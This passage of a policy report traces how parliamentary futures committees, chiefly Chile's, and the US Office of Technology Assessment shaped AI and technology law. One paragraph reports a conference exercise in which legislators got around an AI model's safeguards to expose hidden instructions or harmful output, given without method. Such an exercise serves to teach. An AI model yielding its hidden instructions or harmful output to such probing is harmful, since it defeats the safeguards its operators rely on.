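The Ministry of Science published Chile's first National AI Policy in October 2021. The process and the policy matched much of what the committee's group had requested. A ministry ran the process, the government held two public consultations in 2020 and 2021, and the policy set guidelines for ten years. Its three parts were enabling conditions, such as skills and infrastructure; development and adoption; and ethics, regulation and social effects. The 2019 document covered the same ground under slightly different headings.

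Sources disagree about who started the process. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a critical study from the Universidad Católica of the AI bill, begins its history of the strategy with the committee's expert group. The presidential message that opens the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (2024) begins instead with a group of ministries and their 2019 diagnosis of the need for a policy, which the committee then "complemented". Both accounts have the committee involved from the first year.

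The committee's influence on the policy's content is harder to trace. Nearly every national AI strategy of those years covered skills, adoption and ethics, as the committee's group had found when it compared eight of them, so Chile's ministries could have arrived at the same three parts without reading the document. The committee's clearest contribution was helping to make the case for having a policy at all.

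### Neurorights

In October 2020 the same five senators introduced two proposals on neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or alter brain activity. One would amend the constitution, and the other was an ordinary bill to supply the details. Girardi was working with Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University. Yuste, Goering and colleagues had set out their concerns in *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, a 2017 article in *Nature*. Yuste later campaigned for five "neurorights": mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental enhancement, and protection from biased algorithms. AI is relevant because interpreting brain signals requires software, which usually relies on machine learning.

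Congress passed the amendment with almost no opposition, and it took effect in October 2021 as Law 21.383. The amendment made Chile the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution. It expanded the article protecting life and physical and mental integrity to require that scientific and technological development serve people and respect that integrity. Legislators must regulate how such technology may be used on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it.

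The accompanying bill was more radical. The senators' original draft placed neural data under Chile's organ transplant law, so a person could donate it but not sell it. The Senate approved the bill in December 2021, but the Chamber of Deputies had not passed it when the first case reached court, so no statute had yet defined the constitutional protection.

Girardi brought that case himself after leaving the Senate in 2022. He had bought an Insight, a wireless consumer headset made by the American company Emotiv, which records electrical activity in the brain and sends the recordings to the company's servers. Girardi had a free account and could not export his own recordings without paying for a licence. He argued that storing the data on Emotiv's servers exposed him to hacking, re-identification and commercial use that he had not agreed to. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms, that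 it kept research data in a form that did not identify him, and that the headset was not a medical device.

The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected his claim. In August 2023 the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Girardi v. Emotiv*. The judges held that agreeing to use a product is not consent to research on one's data, for which Chilean law requires specific consent. They ordered the company to delete his recordings and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. They also said the authorities should assess such technology before it goes on sale in Chile.

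In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022) criticises the wider neurorights campaign for seeking laws against a risk that has not arrived. He argues that the proposed rights inflate the list of human rights and treat the brain as exceptional without good reason. Chile's constitution lends him some support, since it already protected mental integrity and, from 2018, personal data. In *The Unintended Consequences of Chile's Neurorights Constitutional Reform*, Fins (2022), an American physician who works with people with severe brain injuries, objects that a right to protection from neurotechnology does little for patients who need access to it, and that vague wording could discourage research that might help them.

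Defenders answer that companies were already collecting the data and that Chile was simply the first to act. In *Safeguarding Brain Data*, Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) examined the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 29 appeared to have no meaningful limits on their access to users' neural data. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in 2025.

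Both sides are partly right because they have different risks in mind. Companies were selling headsets and storing brain recordings years before 2020, so the privacy risk was real, though few people faced it. Devices that could rewrite someone's identity or override their will did not exist in 2020, so lawmakers could only guess what rules such devices would need. The Emotiv case concerned privacy alone. The judges cited the new amendment but also relied on existing rules about consent to research, and could probably have reached the same result without the amendment.

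This is still a strong result when judged by documented action. The senators who named the risk also drafted the amendment, which became part of the constitution within about a year. Saiegh's figures show that proposals from individual legislators usually fail in presidential systems. Unlike most AI rules, this amendment threatened hardly any business in Chile. The biased and opaque decisions that senators warned about in 2019 affected far more people and many more companies, and those senators responded by requesting a strategy.

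### The AI bill and the advice behind it

The AI bill now before the Senate began as two bills, which the Chamber of Deputies merged. Deputies introduced the first (*boletín*, or bill number, 15.869-19) in April 2023. President Gabriel Boric sent Congress the second (16.821-19), backed by 11 ministries, on 7 May 2024.

Boric's message gives the Senate committee its own heading among the bill's antecedents. In 2023 the committee brought together more than 120 people, including philosophers, journalists, engineers and database specialists. Slides from the then science minister, published by the business association ICARE (2024), describe a working group with five subgroups and say that both the bill and the AI policy took account of its work. *Proyecto Ley IA* (CCS, 2025), a later presentation hosted by the Santiago Chamber of Commerce, goes further, saying that the bill incorporates that work.

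According to Amunátegui and colleagues, participants in the committee's 2023 work agreed on the need to regulate AI's fundamental principles but wanted to avoid over-regulation. They report that the committee concluded Chile was not ready for a framework law, a single general statute for the whole field. It preferred to examine how AI was being used under existing laws and find out which of them no longer fitted. Boric then proposed a framework law. Amunátegui and colleagues oppose such a law, so they have a reason to emphasise the committee's conclusion. If they report it correctly, the government credited the committee while going against its main advice, and the acknowledgement in the message is weaker evidence of the committee's influence than it appears.

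The bill follows the EU AI Act in sorting uses of AI by risk. Uses with an unacceptable risk are banned, high-risk and limited-risk uses carry obligations, and the fourth category covers uses with no evident risk. Boric's message gives examples of dangerous uses, including:

- manipulating people through techniques they cannot consciously perceive
- scoring citizens on their social behaviour
- building face recognition databases from pictures collected indiscriminately online
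- assessing people's emotions at work, at school, at the border or in criminal proceedings

Several of the 2019 concerns, including discrimination, opacity and delegated decisions, reappear in the bill. The European model also includes them, so the bill's text can't show which of the two the ministry drew on.

In the Chamber of Deputies, the bill shrank from 32 permanent articles to 18, and deputies removed a technical council on AI. The Chamber's own committee on the future and science heard more than 35 witnesses and organisations in 2023 and 2024, and the government amended its proposal five times. By June 2025 the bill had cleared that committee but was still in the Chamber, according to the Santiago Chamber of Commerce's *Minuta Comite de Apoyo legislativo junio 2025* (2025). The Chamber passed it in the second half of the year and sent it to the Senate, where it went to the Committee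 on Future Challenges.

### General-purpose models and the objections to the bill

The bill has no category for the most capable models. In his message, Boric calls AI a general-purpose technology, but the bill's four risk levels depend on how a system is used, and the same general-purpose model could answer a shop's customers or assist a surgeon. The EU, whose risk levels Chile borrowed, addressed this with separate rules for general-purpose models, including extra duties for those trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The Chilean bill has no equivalent threshold.

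The message does not mention the use of AI for cyber or biological attacks, and it addresses loss of human control only through a general principle of human supervision. The bill's reach is also limited, since it applies to providers, implementers, importers and distributors domiciled in Chile, and none of the leading frontier developers is based there. The maximum fine is 20,000 monthly tax units, about US$1.4 million at December 2026 rates, which would be a minor expense for a leading frontier developer.

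Most criticism at the Chamber's hearings concerned other issues. Amazon called the definitions of unacceptable and high risk too broad and warned that the bill would contradict existing law. ALAI, an association of internet companies in Latin America, predicted heavy paperwork and legal uncertainty, especially over liability. The Transparency Council, the public body that oversees access to government information, warned against regulating too much too early and against restricting systems already in use. One academic witness pointed out that the data protection agency would gain broad new powers with no clear increase in its budget.

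Carlos Amunátegui, a law professor, told deputies that the bill contained unnecessary definitions. The study he later co-wrote gives the example of emotion recognition, which the bill defines and never mentions again. He and his co-authors compare a framework law for AI to a framework law for electricity. They would instead amend each sector's laws, so that the regulators who already supervise banks or hospitals also supervise the AI used there. They also want any AI system audited before the state uses it to allocate benefits, because Chileans don't know which systems the state uses now.

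Sectoral regulation suits the chatbot example well, since a health regulator knows far more about surgery than an AI agency would. It works less well for dangers that come from the model itself. If a model can help someone break into computer systems, it has that ability before any bank or hospital adopts it, and no sectoral regulator would be responsible for testing it. Amunátegui and colleagues come close to this point when they express surprise that the bill does not address tampering with training data. Their other main proposal, technical standards for how developers build models, could cover part of the gap if someone had the power to enforce them on foreign developers.

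### The bill under a new government

José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric in March 2026. In mid-July the Senate committee was still discussing the bill in general terms, according to the National Chamber of Commerce's bill tracker, CNC's *Movimientos proyectos semana del 13 al 17 de julio* (2026). At the end of August the government announced it would replace the whole text. Science minister Ximena Lincolao called Boric's version incongruous and looked to the United States and Singapore for a model that would encourage investment, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). In October she was preparing a more flexible text with no risk categories and called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026).

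Experts quoted by Corvalán (2026), in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, warned that the hard part would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. Within the government, the finance ministry, the ministry that manages relations with Congress and the president's advisers also objected to Lincolao's draft. A proposal to let technology companies write off 100 per cent of their investments at once caused particular concern because of its cost to the treasury, as Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported in early November.

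When the new text the committee had been waiting for did not arrive, its five senators voted unanimously that month to approve the idea of legislating, which in Chile means accepting a bill in principle before debating its clauses. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026), this made Boric's version ready for the full Senate, and the committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments. A purely advisory committee could not have advanced the bill or given the ministry a date to meet in this way. None of the five had been a member in 2019, so the committee's interest in AI had continued after the senators who began it left.

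The government filed its substitute for the AI bill on the day of the deadline. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes a framework law meant to enable AI development and use without prior authorisation, with a strong focus on the state. Penalties would come from sectoral and general laws. The treatment of copyrighted works and the tax incentives remain open for debate.

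Kast's text relies on existing laws for enforcement, and in that respect it is closer to the committee's 2023 advice than the bill that credited that advice. However, the models the minister cited are foreign, and there is no evidence that she took the idea from the committee. Senators must now choose between the two approaches or combine them, and the Chamber of Deputies must agree to any changes. The committee's experts warned in 2019 about cases like that of a job applicant rejected by a company's opaque software. If Kast's text prevails, such an applicant would have to seek a remedy under labour, consumer or data protection law.

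## Newer futures committees in Europe, Latin America and Asia

Chile's committee could move the AI bill forward because the Senate refers bills to it. Most futures committees founded since 2010 do not receive bills. They usually follow Finland's model, in which the committee chooses its own topics and other committees control legislation.

### How far the Finnish model has spread

In *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, Koskimaa and Raunio found that all ten bodies they studied had supporters from several parties and were set up in countries that already had some network of officials, researchers and companies doing foresight. Existing committees are the usual opponents. Germany's Bundestag twice considered and rejected a future-oriented committee because established committees feared a "supercommittee" that could override them in their own fields.

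Estimates of how many parliaments have a futures committee vary widely. Koskimaa and Raunio count ten and Aceituno fourteen, while the IPU's briefing note *Committees of the Future* (2024) puts the number of parliaments with similar committees at "as many as 30" but does not list them. Koskimaa and Raunio surveyed all 192 national legislatures, received replies from only 16 per cent, and then checked every parliament's website, so they are unlikely to have missed twenty committees. They excluded committees that deal only with science, technology or sustainable development, which probably explains much of the gap.

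The lists also differ on details. Aceituno dates Paraguay's body to 2022 and places it in the lower house, while the IPU describes a Senate committee that began work in late 2023. Aceituno's table includes a failed German body with the same name and founding year as the committee in Austria's upper house. Both countries call their upper house the Bundesrat, so the German entry may be a duplicate.

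The bodies differ most in what they can do with a bill.

| Country | Since | Form | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1993 | Committee | Replies to the government's Report on the Future; occasional opinions on bills |
| Chile | 2012 | Senate committee | Reviews bills and votes on them |
| Brazil | 2013 | Senate committee | Holds hearings and publishes reports |
| Austria | 2015 | Upper-house committee | Consults experts and publishes reports |
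| Estonia | 2017 | Research centre | Writes scenarios and briefs members |
| Iceland | 2018 | Committee, in parliament since 2021 | Gives opinions when other committees ask |
| South Korea | 2018 | Research institute | Studies long-term trends |
| Philippines | 2019 | Senate committee | Promotes foresight in government and backs related bills |
| Lithuania | 2020 | Committee | Reviews and proposes legislation |
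| Uruguay | 2021 | Joint committee of both chambers | Writes scenarios and an annual report |
| Paraguay | 2023 | Advisory Senate committee | Gives opinions on bills |

Paraguay's advisory futures committee received 28 bills and executive policies in its 2023–2024 session and gave opinions on nine. It will also lead the review of a May 2025 Senate bill on AI that focuses on high-risk systems, according to the IPU's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a list covering 68 countries. Iceland's committee has held a seminar on AI and reviewed the government's AI action plan.

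The IPU compiles its list from what parliaments report and updates it monthly, so it is a good place to look for signs that a futures body influenced an AI law. An omission proves little by itself, but a parliament has no obvious reason to leave out a success by its own committee.

### Committees in Lithuania, Uruguay and the Philippines

Lithuania's parliament, the Seimas, created its Committee for the Future in late 2020. Its 19 members may take up any policy area, and the parliament's statute makes them responsible for innovation and technological progress. They also work with the government on the national strategy, Lithuania 2050. When the committee makes recommendations, ministries must report what they have done about them. In May 2022 it adopted a resolution on energy independence that set out measures for three ministries, and the energy ministry responded with a plan to make public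 buildings more efficient by 2030. Ministries can evade particular measures that they must report on less easily than the broad resolutions of Finland's committee.

There is no evidence that the committee has used this power on AI or influenced AI law. In May 2024 the Seimas adopted a resolution calling for responsible use of AI in the public sector and the protection of human rights and national security, but the IPU does not credit the futures committee with it. In January 2025 the Seimas approved a proposal from the Ministry of Economy and Innovation for one of the EU's first AI sandboxes, in which companies can test systems under a regulator's supervision.

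Uruguay's parliament set up its Special Committee for the Future in 2021, after years of interest from members across the political spectrum. Its 15 members come from both chambers and meet every month with a permanent advisory group of universities, think tanks and other organisations. By law, the last Monday of September is the Day of the Future, when both chambers receive the committee's annual report. Members choose the committee's topics, and for 2022 they chose the future of work.

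In February 2025 the committee published a report on how AI, quantum computing, nanotechnology and biotechnology would affect jobs in a knowledge-intensive society, and urged parliament to become better at anticipating such changes. The report came more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and its call for better anticipation was too general to turn into legislation.

Uruguay's AI bills deal with a different risk, deepfakes. One would restrict deepfakes of candidates during election campaigns, and another would criminalise distributing sexual deepfakes made without the victim's consent. The lower house passed the second bill in December 2025, and the Senate's human rights and gender equality committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. The futures committee had no visible part in either bill, and no law shows its influence on AI policy.

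The Philippine Senate established its Committee on Sustainable Development Goals, Innovation and Futures Thinking in 2019, with 15 senators. It has been more active in government planning than most of its counterparts. According to the IPU, it led efforts to open futures offices in the departments of education, health, and science and technology, and to fund foresight across government agencies. It also supports a Sustainable Budgeting Act, which would require the budget process to consider sustainability.

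Much of this work has depended on one senator, Pia Cayetano, who chaired the committee in its early years. Depending on one politician is a risk for any futures body. Israel's commission ended the same year the politician who had initiated it retired.

Cayetano has also introduced a bill to regulate AI. It is an individual senator's proposal, so it is better evidence of her interest in the subject than of the committee's influence. Members of the House of Representatives had also introduced nine AI bills by 2025, six of them general frameworks, and a House committee asked a working group to merge them. The IPU's list includes no Philippine AI bill that has become law. The committee has changed how some departments plan, but it has had no traceable effect on AI legislation.

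### Research centres in Estonia and South Korea

Estonia's Foresight Centre opened in 2017 in the parliament, the Riigikogu. The government had wanted to house the institute itself, but a few enthusiastic members of parliament won enough support to place it there instead. The centre researches three or four topics a year. Each topic has a steering group of members and senior officials that meets four or five times a year.

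About a third of the Riigikogu's members belong to these groups, but Koskimaa and Raunio report that only around one in ten takes an active interest in the centre. In 2019 the Riigikogu's committees and party groups heard its results 15 times. Under this arrangement, members have regular contact with analysts but don't have to write reports themselves.

In November 2024 the centre held a conference on personalised public services and AI. Speakers expected efficiency gains but worried that automated services could make the state seem more distant to citizens. The concern was reasonable but not new, and the centre made no traceable legislative proposal to address it. Three months later the Riigikogu passed a law under which manufacturers must assess the risks of AI in their products. The duty came with the implementation of an EU product safety regulation, and nothing connects it to the centre.

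South Korea offers the best test of whether a research body can influence AI legislation, because it has a general AI law. Two successive Speakers of the National Assembly wanted a futures committee, but members and the finance ministry opposed it, and the Assembly created a research institute instead. The National Assembly Futures Institute opened in 2018 with a staff of senior researchers. The Speaker appoints its president and approves its budget and work plan. Committees may ask for its findings, but it has no formal right to submit statements to them. Its subjects have included the future of the Korean peninsula, the labour market and the measurement of happiness.

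In December 2024 the National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law set up a national AI committee and an AI safety research institute, and it regulates generative AI and "high-impact" AI. The IPU mentions a different body, the National Assembly Research Service, in connection with this work. In October 2024 the service proposed legislation to label AI-generated content so that people could detect deepfakes. In December it published proposals on the wider risks of AI, and in March 2025 it listed what the government needed to put in place before the law took effect.

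Even the research service's influence is uncertain, because members had already introduced many of the bills. But it published its view of what a law should contain when the Assembly was about to vote on the subject. The Futures Institute has no documented role in the Basic Act. Its independence from daily legislative business gives researchers time to study slow changes, but it also means they have no regular opportunity to put their findings into a bill.

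### The world summits

Futures committees have also tried to influence AI policy together. Finland hosted their first world summit in Helsinki in 2022. According to Aceituno, delegates discussed the environment, technology regulation and cooperation between parliaments, and agreed on eight points to guide later work. She mentions no specific declaration on AI.

The second summit met in Montevideo from 25 to 27 September 2023 and focused mainly on AI. It drew more than 300 participants from 70 parliaments. The final text, the IPU's *Second World Summit of the Committees of the Future 2023* (2023), is the boldest statement on AI from any of these bodies. Delegates warned that AI might act autonomously and solve new problems in ways beyond human ability, and noted that many experts thought this possible within five years, or by 2028. They called this "artificial general intelligence or frontier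 AI", although the two terms normally have different meanings.

Lydia Garrido, the summit's main organiser, chaired the Uruguayan branch of the Millennium Project, an international futures research network. In its *Mini Trip Report* (2023), the network argued that regulating the move from narrow to general AI could be the hardest challenge humanity has ever faced, and that national legislatures would determine whether that regulation succeeded.

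In response, the delegates asked parliaments to prepare rules for both current AI and future general AI, and to work with the UN on a convention on AI. They also asked countries to agree on common standards and avoid a race that ignored ethics and rights. The delegates came closer to the problem of losing control of AI than the Chilean senators had in 2019. But they did not explain how people might lose control, which tests developers should have to pass, or who should be able to stop an unsafe system, so legislators who agreed with them would still have had to work out what to write in a bill.

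Delegates asked for an online world map of parliamentary action on AI, and in February 2025 the IPU began publishing a list of such action by country. The list serves the same purpose, although the IPU does not say that the request prompted it. Delegates also made larger requests, but no UN convention on AI has followed, and there is no sign that any parliament has adopted rules for general AI because of the summit. In Uruguay, the host country, AI bills have focused on deepfakes.

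The third summit, in Santiago in January 2025, was more cautious. Seventeen delegations discussed AI alongside the oceans, outer space and digitalisation. In the outcome document, the IPU's *Third World Summit of the Committees of the Future* (2025), they promised to seek laws on fast-moving technologies such as AI that respect human rights, support innovation and limit risks. They also wanted to explore flexible legislation that could adapt as evidence came in. The document no longer mentioned general AI. Chile's AI bill was already in Congress by then, so the summit cannot have prompted it, and no other AI law can be traced to the meeting.

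Delegates in Montevideo agreed to hold summits at least once a year, but the next one took place sixteen months later. Delegates in Santiago invited Kenya and Morocco to propose hosting the fourth, and Uganda also expressed interest. No fourth summit appears to have met. The committees therefore have no regular occasion to ask one another what they did about earlier declarations.

### The Kuala Lumpur conference

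The IPU's conference on AI in Kuala Lumpur, held from 28 to 30 November 2025, was not limited to futures committees. The IPU organised it with the Malaysian parliament, the UN Development Programme and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA). About 200 members, parliamentary staff and experts attended. According to the CPA's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails*, members expressed deep concern that AI was developing without adequate safeguards.

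Their declaration was mostly practical. As the IPU (2025) summarised it, parliaments should:

- assess whether they are ready for AI and adopt a strategy
- regulate AI, especially misinformation and AI-generated imitations in political life
- support public education about AI
- look for weaknesses in existing laws on data protection, privacy and cybersecurity
- investigate gender bias and other bias in AI development

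*Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future*, by Blythyn and Price, two members of the Welsh Parliament (the Senedd), describes an exercise at the meeting in which participants got around an AI model's safeguards to reveal hidden instructions or produce harmful output. The exercise probably taught members more about the limits of safeguards than another speech would have. Participants also recommended finding out where governments already use AI and auditing existing laws before rushing into new AI statutes. Chile's committee reportedly reached similar conclusions in 2023.

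Some commitments had deadlines. Participants in the session on gender agreed to put a question to a minister within three months and to start or support a committee inquiry within twelve. These promises are small, but others can check whether members kept them. The Welsh delegation also secured a late addition to the declaration that would have parliaments help design a shared AI platform for research, scrutiny and drafting. The platform would help small parliaments that can't afford their own tools, though it concerns how parliaments use AI more than how they regulate it.

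Kenya was already moving toward an AI law before the conference. Its National Assembly had called for AI regulation in June 2025, five months earlier. Kenya's parliament sent a delegation to the conference, and its Senate began debating a general AI bill less than three months later, in February 2026, so the conference could easily receive too much credit for the bill. The Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* records speakers' warnings about AI-generated campaign material and the power of a few large companies, which may have helped senators make their case. There is no evidence that the conference produced an AI law in Kenya or anywhere else.

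The IPU continued the work in 2026 with a webinar on the most severe dangers of AI, part of a series following the declaration. The programme, *Extreme risks from AI*, identified four: attacks on computer systems, including those that control nuclear weapons; help for non-experts in making biological and chemical weapons; manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy; and loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. Speakers included members of the US House of Representatives and the European Parliament. Misuse for attack and loss of control were now on the agenda of an international parliamentary body, but only for discussion, and no parliament had a duty to respond.

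### Committees for AI alone

After ChatGPT's release, many parliaments created AI committees instead of giving the subject to a futures committee. Israel's parliament formed an AI subcommittee in July 2023, and Poland's did so in January 2024. Australia's Senate set up a temporary committee in March 2024, and that November it recommended laws for high-risk uses of AI. Such committees start too late to give early warning, but parliaments usually create them when members are ready to consider legislation.

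Although Brazil's Senate has had a futures committee since 2013, the Senate gave the work of reviewing AI bills and drafting alternatives to a new temporary committee. The Senate approved a general AI bill in December 2024, the month the temporary committee finished its work.

Ireland's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence began in May 2025. It has nine members from the lower house and five senators, according to the opinion article *Any shifts in employment patterns as a result of AI* (2025). It held hearings in five months of that year and published its first interim report, with 85 recommendations, on 16 December. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reported that the committee wanted a coordinated approach across government under a national AI office, and wanted to become permanent.

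Several of the recommendations were specific enough to put into law. The committee asked for compulsory assessments of the effects of high-risk algorithms and more resources for human rights bodies. It wanted the AI office to have the independence, money and technical staff to do its job. According to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*, it also thought Ireland should treat the EU AI Act as a "minimum baseline" that Irish law could go beyond.

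There is no sign of a formal government reply, so the government's bill is the best evidence of its response. In early 2026 the enterprise minister sent an outline of the bill to the parliament's enterprise committee rather than its AI committee. At the last of the enterprise committee's four hearings, in May, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission warned that the proposed oversight might not be independent enough (IHREC, *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation*, 2026). On 9 June the AI committee published a second interim report with 39 recommendations, including that the AI office should be outside any government department (FoxxeLabs, *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms*, 2026).

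The government published the bill ten days later. It would create an AI Office of Ireland as an independent statutory body to coordinate the sector regulators, according to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing by the parliament's research service (Lynch and Davis, 2026). This is the kind of office the AI committee wanted, but the committee's influence on the result is unclear. It had asked for independence before the outline appeared, but the human rights commission had asked for the same thing, and the EU Act requires national authorities to act independently in any case.

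The committee had proposed the EU Act as a minimum, but the government went no further. It described the bill as a technical measure that adds nothing to the duties EU law places on companies.

Members also had little chance to press the point because of the timetable. When Lynch and Davis completed their briefing on 23 June, the enterprise committee had not yet published its report on the outline. The lower house debated the bill the next day and finished the stage at which members consider its general principles, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026).

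## The US Office of Technology Assessment and what followed its closure

The futures committees in Lithuania, Uruguay and the Philippines depend on outside experts for most of what they know about technology. In 1972 the US Congress decided to employ its own experts, creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give members "early indications" of the probable good and bad effects of new technology. Until then Congress had relied heavily on the executive branch, whose officials were often seeking money for the technology they were explaining. During the House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress closed OTA in 1995, after several European parliaments had copied the idea.

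### How the office worked

A board of six senators and six representatives governed OTA, with equal numbers from each party regardless of which held the majority. The board first met in April 1973, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). The chair alternated between the two chambers, and the director attended without a vote.

The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could also request one, and the director could propose one in consultation with the board. The requester therefore usually had power over bills, which Finland's Committee for the Future lacks.

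Russell Peterson, the second director and a former Republican governor of Delaware, wanted OTA to be more independent and had it publish its own list of priorities, ranging from space technology to the effects of technology on productivity and employment. According to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*, his plan was truer to the original idea of early warning, but it failed because Congress also expected the office to serve its committees.

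Congress gave the office $2 million for 1974 and $21.3 million for 1995. From 1985 the law capped its permanent staff at 143, and contractors supplied much of the specialist knowledge. It produced about 750 publications in all, including full assessments, background papers and technical memoranda.

For a full assessment, the staff typically recruited an advisory panel, commissioned papers, held workshops and sent drafts to outside reviewers. They then published a set of options and left the choice to Congress. According to Peter Blair, who wrote a history of OTA, its designers wanted reports that informed debate without recommending a policy. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University recalled that a report could take 18 months or more.

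### Automation, AI and the monitored worker

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) grew out of a 1981 public workshop on robotics. It examined programmable automation, which includes robots, computer-aided design and other equipment that manufacturers can reprogram for new tasks. The analysts judged it unlikely to cause much unemployment nationally in the near term, but thought it could worsen unemployment in regions that depended on metalworking.

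The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found factory automation immature in many areas, yet good enough for most of the uses manufacturers had in mind. In the technical chapter of its final report, it wrote that factories had only begun to exploit the tools already on sale. The effects on workers would therefore depend largely on how managers used existing machines. Automation would improve factory work if it took over dangerous or unpleasant tasks and left people with varied work and decisions to make. Congress already had OTA's interim memorandum on labour and training, *Automation and the Workplace* (1983), published thirteen months before the final report.

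The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined AI directly in a February 1985 study of information technology research. A House subcommittee had asked about the state of American research, and OTA chose AI as one of four case studies, alongside computer architecture, fibre optics and software engineering. The chapter, *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, covered expert systems (which apply rules taken from human specialists), the market for AI products, and Strategic Computing, a military programme to develop machine intelligence. The wider study concerned staffing, institutions and foreign competition, so it treated AI mainly as a field that the country might want to support, which does not count as a warning under this report's test.

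In December 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) described how computers were changing employment, skills and the quality of working life for about 45 million office workers. Its next study of the subject, *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), dealt with employers who used computers to measure how fast and accurately people worked. *The Electronic Supervisor* warned that an employer could use telephone records to build a profile of someone's contacts and harass them with it, and that managers might monitor people simply for the sake of control. The law mostly recognised employers' interests, and the great majority of office workers had no union to negotiate for them.

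The study gave a specific warning about surveillance 35 years before ChatGPT. It identified the people at risk, the mechanism and the gap in the law, although the software of the time only counted and recorded. Ten years later, Rosenberg's *The Workplace on the Verge of the 21st Century* listed privacy, fairness and stress-related illness among the study's concerns.

Members of Congress noticed OTA's findings on workplace monitoring. Representative Don Edwards spoke of "an epidemic of monitoring", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Growing concern about privacy on the job*. Senators Paul Simon and Paul Wellstone later sponsored a bill that would only have required employers to notify people about electronic monitoring at work. Simon cited OTA's findings at a U.S. Senate hearing, but the bill never became law.

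OTA's caution may have contributed. The UC Berkeley Labor Center's *35 Years Under Electronic Monitoring and Still Waiting for Worker Rights* faults the office for recommending a "wait and see" approach on the grounds that there was too little data to justify regulation. "Recommending" may be too strong, since OTA was supposed to offer options, but the criticism illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. Decades of later research found that monitoring increased stress and caused other harms, but by then employers had built it into ordinary work.

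### The 1986 privacy study and the 1988 Act

OTA had more effect on the government's own use of computers. Computer matching means comparing two sets of records to find people who appear in both, or whose details disagree. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022) describes an early case from 1977, when a federal department compared government payrolls with welfare records to find employees receiving improper payments. A match based on a wrong or outdated record can cause an innocent person to lose benefits.

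The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs and a House Judiciary subcommittee requested the study that the Office of Technology Assessment published as *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986). Priscilla Regan was its principal author. Her team worked with a 20-member panel that included an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer, business executives and Alan Westin, whose definition of privacy underlay the Privacy Act of 1974. They also held a workshop with officials who dealt with benefit fraud, and several government departments reviewed drafts.

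Nobody in government was collecting the basic facts, so the team surveyed the agencies itself, and more than 140 of their components replied. Only 3 of 37 had analysed the costs and benefits of a match beforehand, and 4 had done so afterwards. Agencies audited about 13 per cent of their record systems for quality. Of 100 components that answered a question on staffing, 33 had less than one person working on privacy and 34 had just one. Regan and her colleagues concluded that new technology had eroded the protections of the Privacy Act, and that agencies were building a national database of most Americans without any law creating one.

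A first bill on computer matching was before the Senate in August 1986, two months after the report came out. The Congressional Record index on govinfo lists it as S. 2756, with provisions for data integrity boards and for verifying the data that agencies shared. A later version became law on 18 October 1988 as the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act. Several of its provisions deal with problems that Regan's team had documented.

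| Problem or gap in the 1986 study | Response in the 1988 Act |
|---|---|
| Agencies seldom weighed the costs and benefits of a match | Agencies must do so and document specific savings |
| People often did not know about a match | Agencies must notify them |
| Agencies did not know how accurate their records were | Agencies must verify a result before cutting a benefit, and let the person contest it |
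| Few staff worked on privacy, and no forum weighed it against efficiency | Each participating agency must have a data integrity board |
| Computer profiling fell outside the Privacy Act | No general rules on profiling |
| No independent body oversaw agencies | No data protection board |

The committee that requested the study also handled the bill, so a connection between the two is likely. But its members were already interested in the subject. One of its subcommittees had held hearings on computer matching in December 1982, and a House committee criticised the government's oversight in 1983. The White House budget office had told agencies to analyse costs and benefits as early as 1979. Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), was also advising on matching. In *S. 2756, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1986* (1986), it commented on the first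 bill, and another GAO team studied how to assess what matches cost and saved.

Ortiz cites OTA's findings but attributes the Act to members' concerns about weak controls and unfair treatment rather than to the office. OTA probably supplied evidence for a law that members already wanted, and may have influenced its contents. The office was created to give Congress this kind of help, and few other foresight bodies have a case as well documented.

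Five years after the law passed, GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) found that it had made little difference to the quality of agencies' decisions or the analyses behind them. The original Senate bill would also have covered matches with companies, but the House removed that part. Congress did not create the independent data protection board that OTA had listed as an option, and *In Support of a Data Protection Board in the United States* (Rotenberg, 1991) was still arguing for one. In 1995 Congress also ended the reports it received on the number of matching programmes.

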